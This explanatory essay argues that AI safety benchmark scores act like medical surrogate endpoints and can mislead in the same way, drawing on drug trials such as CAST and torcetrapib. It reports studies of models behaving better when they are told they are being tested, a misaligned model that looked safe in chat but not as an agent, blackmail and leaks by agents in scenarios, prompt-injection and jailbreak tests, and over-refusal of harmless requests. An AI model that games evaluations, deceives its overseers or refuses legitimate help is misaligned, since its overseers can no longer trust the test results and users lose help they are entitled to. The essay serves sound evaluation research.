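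The review also found that 143 of the benchmarks (68%) use single-turn exchanges, which can't detect a model that gives in after an hour of persuasion or one that gradually encourages a user's delusion. Fixed data is used in 186 (89%), and a developer can train a model on it, deliberately or not. The model might then improve much more on the published prompts than on similar ones.

Most of the benchmarks don't measure how severe a failure is. In 166 of them (79%), the main or only measure is a pass or fail rate. Only 36 distinguish between levels of harm, and 14 of those have a principled basis for the levels they use. Numerical scales such as toxicity scores don't solve this, because the relationship between their points and real harm is usually unknown. Elsewhere in the paper, Yu and colleagues combine failure rates with estimates of exposure, severity and legal liability.

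Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indicative. They counted obscure benchmarks the same as ones that every large developer runs, so the counts are better evidence of what researchers have built than of what companies check before releasing a model. Still, only 72 of the 210 benchmarks come with a statement of which risks they leave out, so users of the others have to work out the gaps themselves.

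Kaur measured how far test prompts differ from real ones by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench prompts with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. The average similarity between benchmark prompts was 0.18 by one method of comparing text and 0.19 by another. The similarity between benchmark prompts and real queries was about 0.06 by both methods.

Requests for help with crimes predictably look different from ordinary questions. This difference is a good reason not to read a failure rate on AdvBench as the share of everyday conversations that go wrong. It is little evidence about malicious users, because a test could differ greatly from everyday use and still be close to what attackers send, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could show whether AdvBench resembles them. Similar wording is also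 an imperfect guide to similar behaviour, since a model may refuse two requests that share almost no words.

Safety tests sometimes measure a different system from the one readers have in mind. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a benchmark updated as governments regulate new risks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both got perfect scores of 1.00. Filters on the companies' APIs had blocked the prompts before they reached either model. Among models that produced their own responses, scores ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The perfect scores accurately describe the products if customers get the same filters, but they aren't evidence of how safe the underlying models are.

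### Whether a score measures one thing

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure, which psychologists call the construct. For example, a questionnaire about extraversion has construct validity if people who score highly are more outgoing. For safety tests, one possible construct is a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) looked for harmful refusal in HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that averages five datasets into one score. Four of the datasets plausibly measure it. On three of those, models passed between 92% and 94% of items on average, and almost every model passed almost every item, so the models are hard to tell apart. Only the fourth, HarmBench, with an average of 67%, had enough variation to analyse.

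Stewart and colleagues tested whether a single tendency to refuse determined the results of 81 models on 398 HarmBench items. If it did, one number per model, together with the characteristics of each item, should predict which items the model passes. Predictions were clearly better with three numbers per model: one for direct requests, one for requests inside a longer context, and one for requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The numbers for direct requests and requests in context had a correlation of 0.79, but their correlations with the copyright number were only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest this is because reproducing a text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it in training.

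Because HarmBench mixes copyright requests with more dangerous ones, a model's overall failure rate can fall sharply without any change in how it handles the dangerous requests. Suppose a model fails on 60 of the 100 copyright requests and on 20 of the other 300, a failure rate of 20%. If its developer prevents 40 of the copyright failures, the overall rate falls to 10%. The developer can report a 50% reduction, although the model is as likely as before to help with cybercrime or chemical weapons.

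The mixture of request types can also distort comparisons between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated overall ability got different results on 13 items. When the researchers matched the models separately on each of the three types of request, results differed on only one item. The comparison included only 21 models from one company and 11 from the other, so this is suggestive at best. Stewart and colleagues also used HELM's scoring, in which two language models act as judges, so the pattern might be different with the original version of HarmBench.

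*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by two independent researchers and two from UK AISI, examined how different tests relate to each other. It collected results for 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. Item response theory is a statistical method from educational testing that estimates three things together: the ability of each test-taker, the difficulty of each question, and how sharply each question separates strong test-takers from weak ones.

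For the 134 models with complete results, a single factor explained 47% of the variation in ability across the eight benchmarks, and three factors explained 77%. The first factor, labeled refusal strictness, covers HarmBench, SORRY-Bench (another test of harmful requests) and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark. It also includes OR-Bench-Hard, which measures whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful, but stricter models tend to score lower on that test. The second factor, truthfulness, covers TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer. The third, contextual harm, covers AdvBench and Health-ORSC, a health benchmark.

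Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89, so a developer that reports improvements on both is offering nearly the same evidence twice. Abilities on both benchmarks also had strong negative correlations with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. This is only a tendency across models, and a developer could still improve on all three benchmarks.

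The three factors are less certain than the correlations. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that they can't clearly decide between two factors and three, and that the factors' names are only summaries. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks that score replies by matching strings, so they may group together partly because they share a scoring method.

The study also found that about ten items, chosen for each model, can estimate its score on some of the benchmarks, cutting the cost by 97% to 99%. This is consistent with Kaur's call for thousands of prompts, because ten items may be enough to place a model among others that differ widely but can't detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that a short test that reproduces a benchmark's results is not evidence that the benchmark predicts safety in use.

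They also used the method to look for models that behave differently when tested. They told models that they were being evaluated and instructed them to be as cautious as possible, on either all or some of the items. Two statistical checks together caught 94% to 97% of these runs. They did not try the checks on a model trained to evade them, which would probably be much harder to catch.

Tests for agents agree even less. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four of them on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They had results on three of the tests for the same 18 models. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. InjecAgent measures how well an agent resists hidden instructions (indirect prompt injection), and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. The table shows four of the 18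 models. Higher scores are safer, and the R-Judge figure is the share of safe records that the model labelled safe.

| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

A company that replaced Mistral-Large with Llama-3.1-8B would cut its AgentHarm score for completing harmful tasks from 0.76 to 0.11, a reduction of 86%. However, the success rate of hidden instructions would rise from 19% to 68%. Both results come from published tests, but an advertisement could mention only the first. Llama may also score lower on AgentHarm partly because it is less capable, since the test counts failed attempts at harmful tasks as safe.

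The choice of metric also affects how models rank. R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. A program that labelled every record unsafe would score 0.69 and outrank five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Wang and colleagues did find that, after adjusting for general knowledge, models that did well on AgentHarm also tended to refuse harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The correlation was 0.72, though the interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so this result supports a claim about compliance, not about safety in general. Other patterns in their data did not last. For example, the correlation between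 R-Judge and AgentHarm scores was −0.64 with seven models but 0.02 with 18.

### Safety scores and general capability

A model's safety score may improve simply because the model is more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this in several dozen models in *Safetywashing*, a paper named after the practice of presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. They combined each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then calculated how strongly scores on each safety benchmark correlated with it. About half of the benchmarks had a high correlation. In this table of examples, a positive figure means that more capable models got safer scores.

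| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting attacks written by people | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

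As with R-Judge, the result can depend more on the metric than on the subject being tested. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it expresses 70% confidence. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, because it also depends on how often the model is right. Another measure, which isolates the error in the stated confidence, had a correlation of only 20.1%.

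Ren and colleagues studied models such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mixtral, which are now far behind the best. Later studies, mostly using different tests, have found weaker or less consistent links between safety scores and capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests agents' tendencies in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general quality. Wang and colleagues found that models with more general knowledge tended to be worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models, but this shrank to −0.16 across 40 models. The finding that half of safety benchmarks correlate with capability is therefore best treated as specific to the tests and models studied in 2024, and researchers need to recheck each test as models change.

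An improvement on a safety test can be real even if scores on the test correlate highly with capability. If a model gives fewer false answers about medicine because it knows more, its users are better off. But the same increase in knowledge may also make the model more useful to someone building a weapon, which a test of truthfulness would not measure. Ren and colleagues make a similar argument, and recommend that designers of safety tests report the correlation with capability. When a developer announces 50% fewer errors on TruthfulQA, it would also help to know how much of the fall came from safety work and how much would have come with any more capable model.

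### Answering questions and taking actions

Many tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. In one TrustLLM item, the model plays a babysitter who must choose between keeping a child safe and exposing the child to something potentially lethal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's answers to such questions poorly predict what it does as an agent.

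They identify four differences between answering a questionnaire and acting as an agent. A questionnaire describes a situation briefly and makes the moral issue obvious, whereas an agent may have to notice it among hundreds of emails and files. A model answering a questionnaire usually picks from a few listed options, while an agent can combine many small actions, each of which might look harmless. An agent also acts over many steps and responds to what happens along the way. Finally, the software around an agent gives it memory and prompts it to plan, which changes how it reaches a decision.

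These differences matter more because models can't reliably predict their own behaviour. Small changes in wording can change a model's answer, even when the meaning stays the same. If a model gives two different answers to the same question about what it would do, at least one is wrong. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite experiments in which models that usually refused harmful requests in a chat often carried them out when acting as agents, without any jailbreak.

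Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and the question still open. Their objection also applies much less to tests such as AgentHarm or Gray Swan's scenarios, in which agents use tools. If every model's failure rate were three times as high in agentic use as in chat, halving the rate in chat would still halve it in agentic use.

One result suggests that improvements in safety test results don't always carry over to other settings. MacDiarmid and colleagues applied a standard form of safety training, based on human feedback, to a misaligned model. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks, so a developer who ran only the chat tests would have overstated the improvement.

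## Medical trials in which the surrogate improved and patients did not

For decades, medical trials have recorded both a surrogate and the final outcome in the same patients, whereas audits of safety tests contain no data on harm.

### Heartbeats, cholesterol and blood sugar

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that begin in the heart's lower chambers, and these people are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppress the extra beats, so doctors hoped they would also prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in patients who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms.

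The trial had two stages, according to its *Preliminary report* (1989). In the first, the researchers tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and found one that worked for 1,727 of them (75%). To count as working, a drug had to suppress 80% to 90% of a patient's arrhythmia, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial*. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned these 1,727 patients, whose surrogate had already responded to treatment, to an active drug or a placebo.

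After an average of 10 months, 33 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide (4.5%) had died of an arrhythmia or survived a cardiac arrest, compared with 9 of the 725 on matching placebos (1.2%). Counting deaths from all causes, 56 patients on the drugs (7.7%) and 22 on placebos (3.0%) died, a risk ratio of 2.5 with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.5. The researchers stopped this part of the trial. In *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, Pratt and Moye called the results especially surprising because these patients started with only a moderate risk of dying from an arrhythmia.

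In the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. Fainting, heart failure, further heart attacks and other non-fatal problems were about equally common in both groups, so tracking only those would not have revealed the excess deaths. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the researchers continued with moricizine and changed the entry rules to recruit patients at higher risk. They stopped that trial early as well, because of excess cardiac deaths.

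The cholesterol drug torcetrapib raises HDL cholesterol and lowers LDL cholesterol by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. Heart attacks are less common in people with more HDL in their blood and more common in people with more LDL. The ILLUMINATE trial enrolled 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. All of them took a statin, a standard drug for lowering LDL, and a randomly chosen half also took torcetrapib.

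In a trial that added torcetrapib to a statin, the drug raised HDL cholesterol by 72% and lowered LDL cholesterol by 25%. But the rate of heart attacks, strokes and other major cardiovascular events was 25% higher than with the statin alone, and the death rate was 58% higher (Nurmohamed, Ditmarsch and Kastelein 2021, *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*). Cardiovascular causes killed 49 patients on torcetrapib and 35 in the comparison group, and other causes killed 40 and 20, respectively. Pfizer, the sponsor, ended the trial after a median follow-up of 550 days.

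Williams, Murthy and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics*, later calculated the risk that doctors would have predicted from the surrogates. They used stored blood samples from several hundred participants and the Framingham score, a standard formula that combines cholesterol, blood pressure and other risk factors. Over three months, the average predicted risk in the torcetrapib group fell from 6.1% to 4.6%, a 25% relative reduction. In the trial, torcetrapib raised the share of patients with a cardiovascular event by 1.2 percentage points. The formula predicted a benefit even though it accounted for torcetrapib's known effect of raising blood pressure.

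A different score, based on nine proteins in the blood, rose by about 1.1 percentage points relative to the comparison group, close to the real increase. That is encouraging, but Williams and colleagues analyzed only one drug, years after it was known to be harmful, and with funding from the company that makes the protein test.

Why torcetrapib did harm is still disputed. Nurmohamed and colleagues blame effects unrelated to CETP, including higher blood pressure and more of the hormone aldosterone, partly because similar effects appeared in animals that have no CETP. *High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that such effects would have had to be enormous to cancel the expected benefits of lower LDL and much higher HDL and then increase deaths as well. This objection assumes that raising HDL should have helped, and trials of similar drugs give little support to that assumption.

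| Drug | Patients in main trial | Rise in HDL | Fall in LDL | Rate of major events relative to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | 15,067 | 72% | 25% | 1.25 |
| Dalcetrapib | 15,871 | 31–40% | negligible | 1.04 |
| Evacetrapib | 12,092 | 95% | 22% | 1.01 |
| Anacetrapib | 30,449 | 138% | 23% | 0.91 |

The cholesterol figures for evacetrapib and anacetrapib come from earlier trials. Only anacetrapib clearly reduced events, and by about as much as its effect on LDL would predict, so little of the reduction can be attributed to HDL. Nurmohamed and colleagues attribute evacetrapib's failure to its trial being too short. This is plausible, but they proposed it after the results were known, and one of their listed affiliations is a company developing a newer drug of the same type.

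The evidence on blood sugar is weaker. Doctors monitor diabetes with glycated haemoglobin, a blood measure that reflects average sugar levels over the previous two or three months. The ACCORD trial randomly assigned 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes to intensive treatment, with a target below 6.0%, or standard treatment, with a target of 7.0% to 7.9%, according to *Hypertension 2008*, a summary from the European Society of Hypertension.

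ACCORD's main paper, *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes*, reports that 257 patients in the intensive group died, compared with 203 in the standard group. The hazard ratio for death was 1.22, with a confidence interval of 1.01 to 1.46. Major cardiovascular events were slightly less common with intensive treatment (352 against 371), but this difference could easily be due to chance. The increase in deaths could conceivably be due to chance too, since the interval almost includes 1 and two other large trials of intensive treatment found no clear increase. ACCORD also compared combinations of several drugs, so the harm may have come from how doctors lowered blood sugar rather than from the lower level itself.

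### Surrogates that held up

Some surrogates have a much better record. *Scoping and targeted reviews to support development of SPIRIT and CONSORT extensions* lists three that regulators have traditionally considered: blood pressure for stroke, LDL for heart attacks, and the amount of HIV in the blood for progression to AIDS. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* also describes blood pressure and, for glaucoma, pressure inside the eye as well established, but it describes considerable doubts about glycated haemoglobin and bone density. Even the better surrogates can be disputed, as *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* lists eye pressure among the failures.

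LDL cholesterol is a good enough surrogate that doctors can convert a change in it into an expected change in harm, as a developer would like to do with a safety score. Each reduction of 1 mmol/L lowers the risk of cardiovascular disease by about 22%, according to Nurmohamed and colleagues. Genetic studies support the relationship, because people who inherit lower LDL through several genes also have less heart disease.

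Even for a surrogate as good as LDL cholesterol, halving the surrogate does not halve the risk. If each 1 mmol/L reduction multiplies the risk by 0.78, halving LDL from 4 to 2 mmol/L multiplies it by 0.78², or 0.61, a reduction of 39%. Halving LDL from 2 to 1 mmol/L reduces the risk by only 22%. A safety score might be just as reliable and still need a similar conversion, which nobody could infer from the score alone.

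LDL can also be hard to measure when it is low. In the anacetrapib trial, the usual laboratory method put LDL 41% lower than in the placebo group, while a more accurate method put it only 17% lower. LDL is generally a good surrogate and had a good record with statins, but it was misleading for torcetrapib, which also had other effects. Patients who took torcetrapib did not improve, even though their LDL fell by a quarter.

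### Four ways a surrogate can mislead

In 1996, the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets described four ways a surrogate can mislead researchers. The first is that the surrogate may correlate with the outcome without causing it. HDL now looks like an example, since drugs that raised it did not prevent heart attacks by doing so. Similarly, in AI safety testing, a developer could train a model to begin every reply with an apology. This would lower the failure rate on a test that looks for refusal phrases, even if harmful instructions followed the apology.

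A surrogate may also measure only one of several causes of the outcome. High blood sugar is one of several causes of heart damage in people with diabetes, so a drug that lowers it leaves the others in place. Similarly, a developer could lower a test's failure rate by teaching a model to refuse the test's phrasing, but attackers who worded their requests differently would still get help.

A treatment sometimes changes the outcome in a way that the surrogate does not reflect, so researchers who look only at the surrogate may miss a benefit or a harm. Similarly, an AI company that banned accounts for repeatedly seeking help with crimes might prevent some of those crimes without changing its model's score on any test.

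Finally, the treatment may have effects unrelated to the disease process, as torcetrapib probably did. Fluoride may be another case. According to *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*, it increased bone density in people with osteoporosis, but they had more fractures. Training an AI model to refuse questions about overdoses might similarly lower its failure rate but also make it refuse to help a parent whose child had just swallowed some pills.

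Even when the biology is sound, measurement problems can make a surrogate appear to improve when patients do not benefit. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* discusses BOLERO-2, a trial of the breast cancer drug everolimus. The drug added 6.5 months to progression-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer getting worse, but did not lengthen overall survival. One possible reason is that patients who had side effects dropped out of the measurement early. If they were also the frailest, the patients who remained would make the drug look better than it was. Testers of AI agents could make a similar mistake by excluding runs that crashed or timed out.

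Doctors may also change a patient's other treatment when the surrogate changes. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* lists this as one reason a surrogate can predict how individual patients will do but not how a treatment will affect them. A similar response seems a serious risk with AI systems. A company that sees a better safety score may give an agent access to more files or stop checking its work, and the extra exposure could outweigh the lower failure rate.

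### The surrogate paradox

The surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves a surrogate that correlates with better outcomes, yet makes the outcomes themselves worse. A small harmful side effect can cause this if it affects everyone who takes the treatment. Suppose 2,000 heart patients join a trial, and half receive a placebo. The drug suppresses extra heartbeats in most of the patients who take it, but raises the risk of death by 4 percentage points for all of them.

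| Group | Patients | Risk of death | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo, few extra beats | 500 | 2% | 10 |
| Placebo, many extra beats | 500 | 6% | 30 |
| Drug, few extra beats | 900 | 6% | 54 |
| Drug, many extra beats | 100 | 10% | 10 |

The drug reduces the number of patients with many extra beats by 80%, from 500 to 100. Patients with few extra beats are less likely to die than those with many, whether or not they take the drug. A doctor who knew only the placebo results would expect the drug to lower deaths by 40%, from 40 to 24 (2% of the 900 patients with few extra beats plus 6% of the 100 with many). Instead, deaths rise by 60%, to 64.

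This doctor can detect the drug's harm only by comparing deaths between patients who took it and patients who did not. Studying the extra heartbeats more closely would not reveal it, because patients with more of them are more likely to die, and this association is just as visible among patients on the drug. For the same reason, a developer might find that conversations with test-like failures more often end in harm, but still not know whether a new model with fewer such failures was safer overall.

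### How much effects on surrogates overstate benefits

Famous failures are a biased sample, because surrogates that worked as expected get less attention. For a more systematic comparison, Ciani, Buyse and colleagues (2013), in *Comparison of treatment effect sizes associated with surrogate and final patient relevant outcomes*, collected randomised trials published in 2005 and 2006 in six leading medical journals. They compared 84 trials whose main outcome was a surrogate with 101 whose main outcome mattered directly to patients. The average odds ratio was 0.51 in the surrogate trials and 0.76 in the others, where lower means a larger benefit. Differences in trial quality did not explain the gap.

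These were different trials of different treatments, so the gap can't be used as a conversion factor. Researchers may choose surrogates in fields where treatments happen to work well. But in 101 trials of drugs for a single disease, advanced colorectal cancer, the effects on surrogates were also larger than the effects on survival.

Some effects shrink even when later trials measure the same surrogate. In *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials of novel therapeutics*, Wallach, Ciani and colleagues (2018) examined 88 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved on the basis of surrogates between 2005 and 2012. They matched the trials that supported approval with later trials of the same drug, for the same condition, using the same surrogate. The odds ratio was 50% more favourable in the original trials for surrogates with a yes-or-no result,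 such as whether a virus was undetectable. Effects on surrogates measured on a continuous scale did not differ on average.

The first result rests on only 12 pairs of trials, and its interval, from 1% to 123%, barely excludes no difference. Still, one would expect some shrinkage when regulators approve the drugs with the best results, because some of those results are partly luck. Similarly, if a developer trains several versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest failure rate, that model's failure rate will probably be somewhat higher on a fresh set of prompts, apart from any difference between the benchmark and real use.

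Wallach and colleagues could make such comparisons for only 27 of the 88 drugs. For the rest, they found no later trial they could match on the same surrogate.

### Approval on a surrogate, with conditions

Regulators accept surrogates because waiting for proof of benefit can also harm patients. Since 1992, the FDA's accelerated approval route has allowed drugs for serious conditions onto the market if they improve a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. A cancer drug might qualify because it shrinks tumours. The manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if they don't.

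Many cancer drugs given accelerated approval have not been shown to benefit patients in later trials. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017, each for one drug and one use. After more than five years, 20 of them (43%) had shown a clinical benefit in a confirmatory trial. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, often because the drug delayed the growth of the cancer, which is itself a surrogate for longer life. Ten had been withdrawn, and trials for the other seven were still under way.

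The remaining 57% are not all failures. A drug can help patients even if its manufacturer has not proved it, and a trial may miss a survival benefit if patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their cancer gets worse. Still, for these cancer drugs, a good result on a reasonable surrogate led to a demonstrated benefit less than half the time.

The FDA has since become stricter. *SurroPilot* (Li and Wei, 2026) reports that 31 cancer drugs have lost an accelerated approval, 25 of them since 2020. In draft guidance issued between 2023 and 2025, the agency says it expects confirmatory trials to be under way by the time it grants approval. Once a drug is on sale, its manufacturer has less reason to hurry, and patients who can get the drug from their doctor have less reason to join a trial.

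Researchers have also explained their surrogates poorly. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* cites an analysis of 626 randomised trials in which 17% used a surrogate as the main outcome, and only a third of those discussed whether it was valid. In *Need for better reporting of trials with surrogate endpoints*, Ciani, Manyara and Taylor (2022) argued for extending the CONSORT guidelines, and SPIRIT, their counterpart for trial protocols, to cover surrogates.

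Under the finished extensions, published in 2024, researchers should state that the main outcome is a surrogate, explain why they chose it, and give the evidence that it predicts the final outcome. AI developers could follow the same rule with almost no extra work. A developer announcing 50% fewer failures would name the harm that the test stands in for and cite any evidence connecting the two, or admit that there is none.

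### Where drugs and AI models differ

Surrogates can fail for AI systems much as they do for drugs. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of health workers who used a language model when deciding which patients to test for conditions such as malaria. The workers preferred the notes they wrote with the model's help, but became no better at testing the patients who needed it. The paper points out that no benchmark alone could have revealed this, because the result depends on what people do with the model's output.

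A safety score is usually less directly connected to the final outcome than a medical surrogate is. Doctors measure cholesterol in the person who may have the heart attack, whereas most safety tests use prompts that no real user sent. Their results are closer to those of a drug tested on cells in a dish. If surrogates measured in real patients often fail to predict how those patients fare, developers have even less reason to assume that an artificial test predicts harm.

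Drugs also stay the same, while AI developers replace their models every few months. Torcetrapib was the same molecule in 2006 as in 2004, so evidence about it accumulated. By the time researchers have linked one model's score to harm, its users may have moved to another. Stijven and Gilbert (2026), in *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices*, use Covid-19 vaccines to illustrate the difficulty. If antibody levels predicted protection across the trials that researchers could have run in 2020 and 2021, that would justify using them in similar trials, but not for vaccines that work differently or against new variants.

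How much this matters for AI depends on what changed between models. A test that has tracked harm through several rounds of similar safety training might reasonably be trusted for the next round, but much less so if the developer switched to a new training method or turned a chatbot into an agent. New models arrive far more often than new drugs, which gives AI researchers more cases for checking whether scores predict behaviour.

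CAST's researchers could attribute the extra deaths to the drugs because chance alone had decided who took them. AI companies can also assign users at random to an old or a new model, but severe harms may be so rare that the experiment needs a huge number of conversations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from two harms per million conversations to one, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, a company would need about 24 million conversations with each model. A large company has that many, but learning about the harms is harder, because they may happen weeks later to people who never used the system, such as fraud victims.

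Counting minor failures because severe ones are too rare could mislead a company, just as the non-fatal problems in CAST would have misled doctors.

The largest difference between a drug and a model's safeguards is that people deliberately try to get around the safeguards. Viruses and bacteria evolve resistance to drugs, but not on purpose. A person who wants help with a crime can rephrase the request, try again or switch to a competitor's model, so a reduction in failures may fade faster than a drug's benefit. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better during the test, whereas measuring cholesterol doesn't change it. Drug trials therefore offer no guide to how long an improvement against attackers will last. They are more useful for accidental harms, where users aren't trying to defeat the safeguards.

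## Whether gains on a test have predicted gains in use

Researchers can check a surrogate against trials that measured both the surrogate and the final outcome. Statisticians have developed methods for this since 1989, mostly for medicine, and in 2026 one of them applied the approach to products built on language models.

### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal definition of a surrogate endpoint in 1989. By his definition, a measure is a valid surrogate if testing whether a treatment affects it is also a valid way to test whether the treatment affects the final outcome. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, review four criteria for checking this:

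1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the final outcome.
3. The surrogate and the final outcome are associated.
4. Among people with the same value of the surrogate, the final outcome does not depend on the treatment.

The fourth criterion is the most demanding. In the previous section's hypothetical heart trial, extra heartbeats meet the first three but fail the fourth, because among patients with few extra beats, 6% of those on the drug died, compared with 2% of those on placebo.

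The criteria are hard to apply. To meet the second, researchers need convincing evidence that the treatment changes the final outcome, and once they have that, they no longer need a surrogate. To meet the fourth, they have to show that the treatment has no further effect, but a trial may fail to find one because it is too small.

In 1992, Freedman and colleagues suggested estimating how much of the treatment's effect the surrogate explains. If β is the effect on the final outcome and β_S is the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate, the proportion explained is 1 − β_S/β. This figure can fall below 0% or above 100%. In two trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, Buyse and colleagues calculated that time to cancer progression explained 134% of the effect on survival. In a trial of a treatment for an eye disease, the estimate was 61%, with a confidence interval from −19% to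 141%. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

A strong correlation between a surrogate and an outcome within a trial doesn't show that improving the surrogate will improve the outcome. The trial randomizes who gets the treatment, not who has a good value of the surrogate. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* that the correlation can mislead if the surrogate and the outcome share a cause. For example, people in a crisis might be more likely both to get bad replies from a chatbot and to come to harm whatever it writes. Bad replies and harm would then occur together even if better replies prevented none of the harm. According to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, surrogates in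 medicine usually pass checks on individual patients but less often predict the effects of treatments.

Researchers also can't observe how one person would have fared both with and without a treatment, so even with unlimited trials they could not tell whether the people whose surrogate improved because of the treatment are the same people whose outcome improved. They can, however, estimate the treatment's average effect on each measure and compare these averages across many trials.

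### Comparing effects across trials

Buyse and colleagues treat each trial as a single observation. Trial i provides a pair of numbers: α_i, the treatment's effect on the surrogate, and β_i, its effect on the final outcome. Researchers plot the pairs, fit a line through them, and calculate how much of the variation in β the line explains. In its simplest form, this is

R²_trial = d_ab² / (d_aa × d_bb)

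where d_aa and d_bb are the variances of the two effects across trials and d_ab is their covariance. An R² of 1 means that the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome exactly, and an R² of 0 means that a straight line through the pairs has no predictive value. This is trial-level surrogacy. Buyse and colleagues also calculate an individual-level R², the squared correlation between the surrogate and the outcome among patients after adjusting for the treatment and the trial. They want both to be close to 1.

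One trial is not enough, because it supplies only one pair of α and β. Researchers can divide β by α to get a conversion rate, but they can't tell whether the rate would be the same for another treatment. The trials also have to differ, because the variation between them is the evidence used to validate a surrogate. *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials* explains that an ordinary meta-analysis combines trials to get a better estimate of one effect, which makes variation a complication. Stijven and Gilbert call the multi-trial approach the gold standard for evaluating surrogates.

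For ovarian cancer, Buyse and colleagues had only four trials, with 1,194 patients. That was too few, so they split the two larger trials by treatment centre, giving 50 units to compare. Effects on time to progression predicted effects on survival very well, with an R² of 0.94 across units and 0.89 across individuals. For the eye disease, they tested whether the change in patients' vision after six months could substitute for the change after a year. The R² was 0.69 across 36 centres and 0.48 across individuals, which they judged too low, even though the surrogate and the outcome were the same measurement taken six months apart.

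The ovarian result, an R² of 0.94, is less secure than it looks. Some units had as few as two patients, and the same patients supplied both effects, so a chance imbalance that made a treatment look good on progression would usually make it look good on survival too. In slides titled *Meta-analysis and validation of surrogate endpoints*, Burzykowski shows that such shared errors can distort the correlation, and describes validation by centre as problematic. Burzykowski also warns that when the final outcome is rare, errors in estimating the treatment's effect on it (β) can obscure the real variation, even in large trials. The same problem would arise with severe harms from AI systems, which are rare.

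When the method works, it provides the conversion that a safety score lacks. Burzykowski analyses ten trials in advanced colorectal cancer, with progression-free survival as the surrogate for overall survival. Correcting for estimation error raised the R² from 0.93 to 0.98, and the fitted line was

ln(HR for death) = −0.003 + 0.807 × ln(HR for progression or death)

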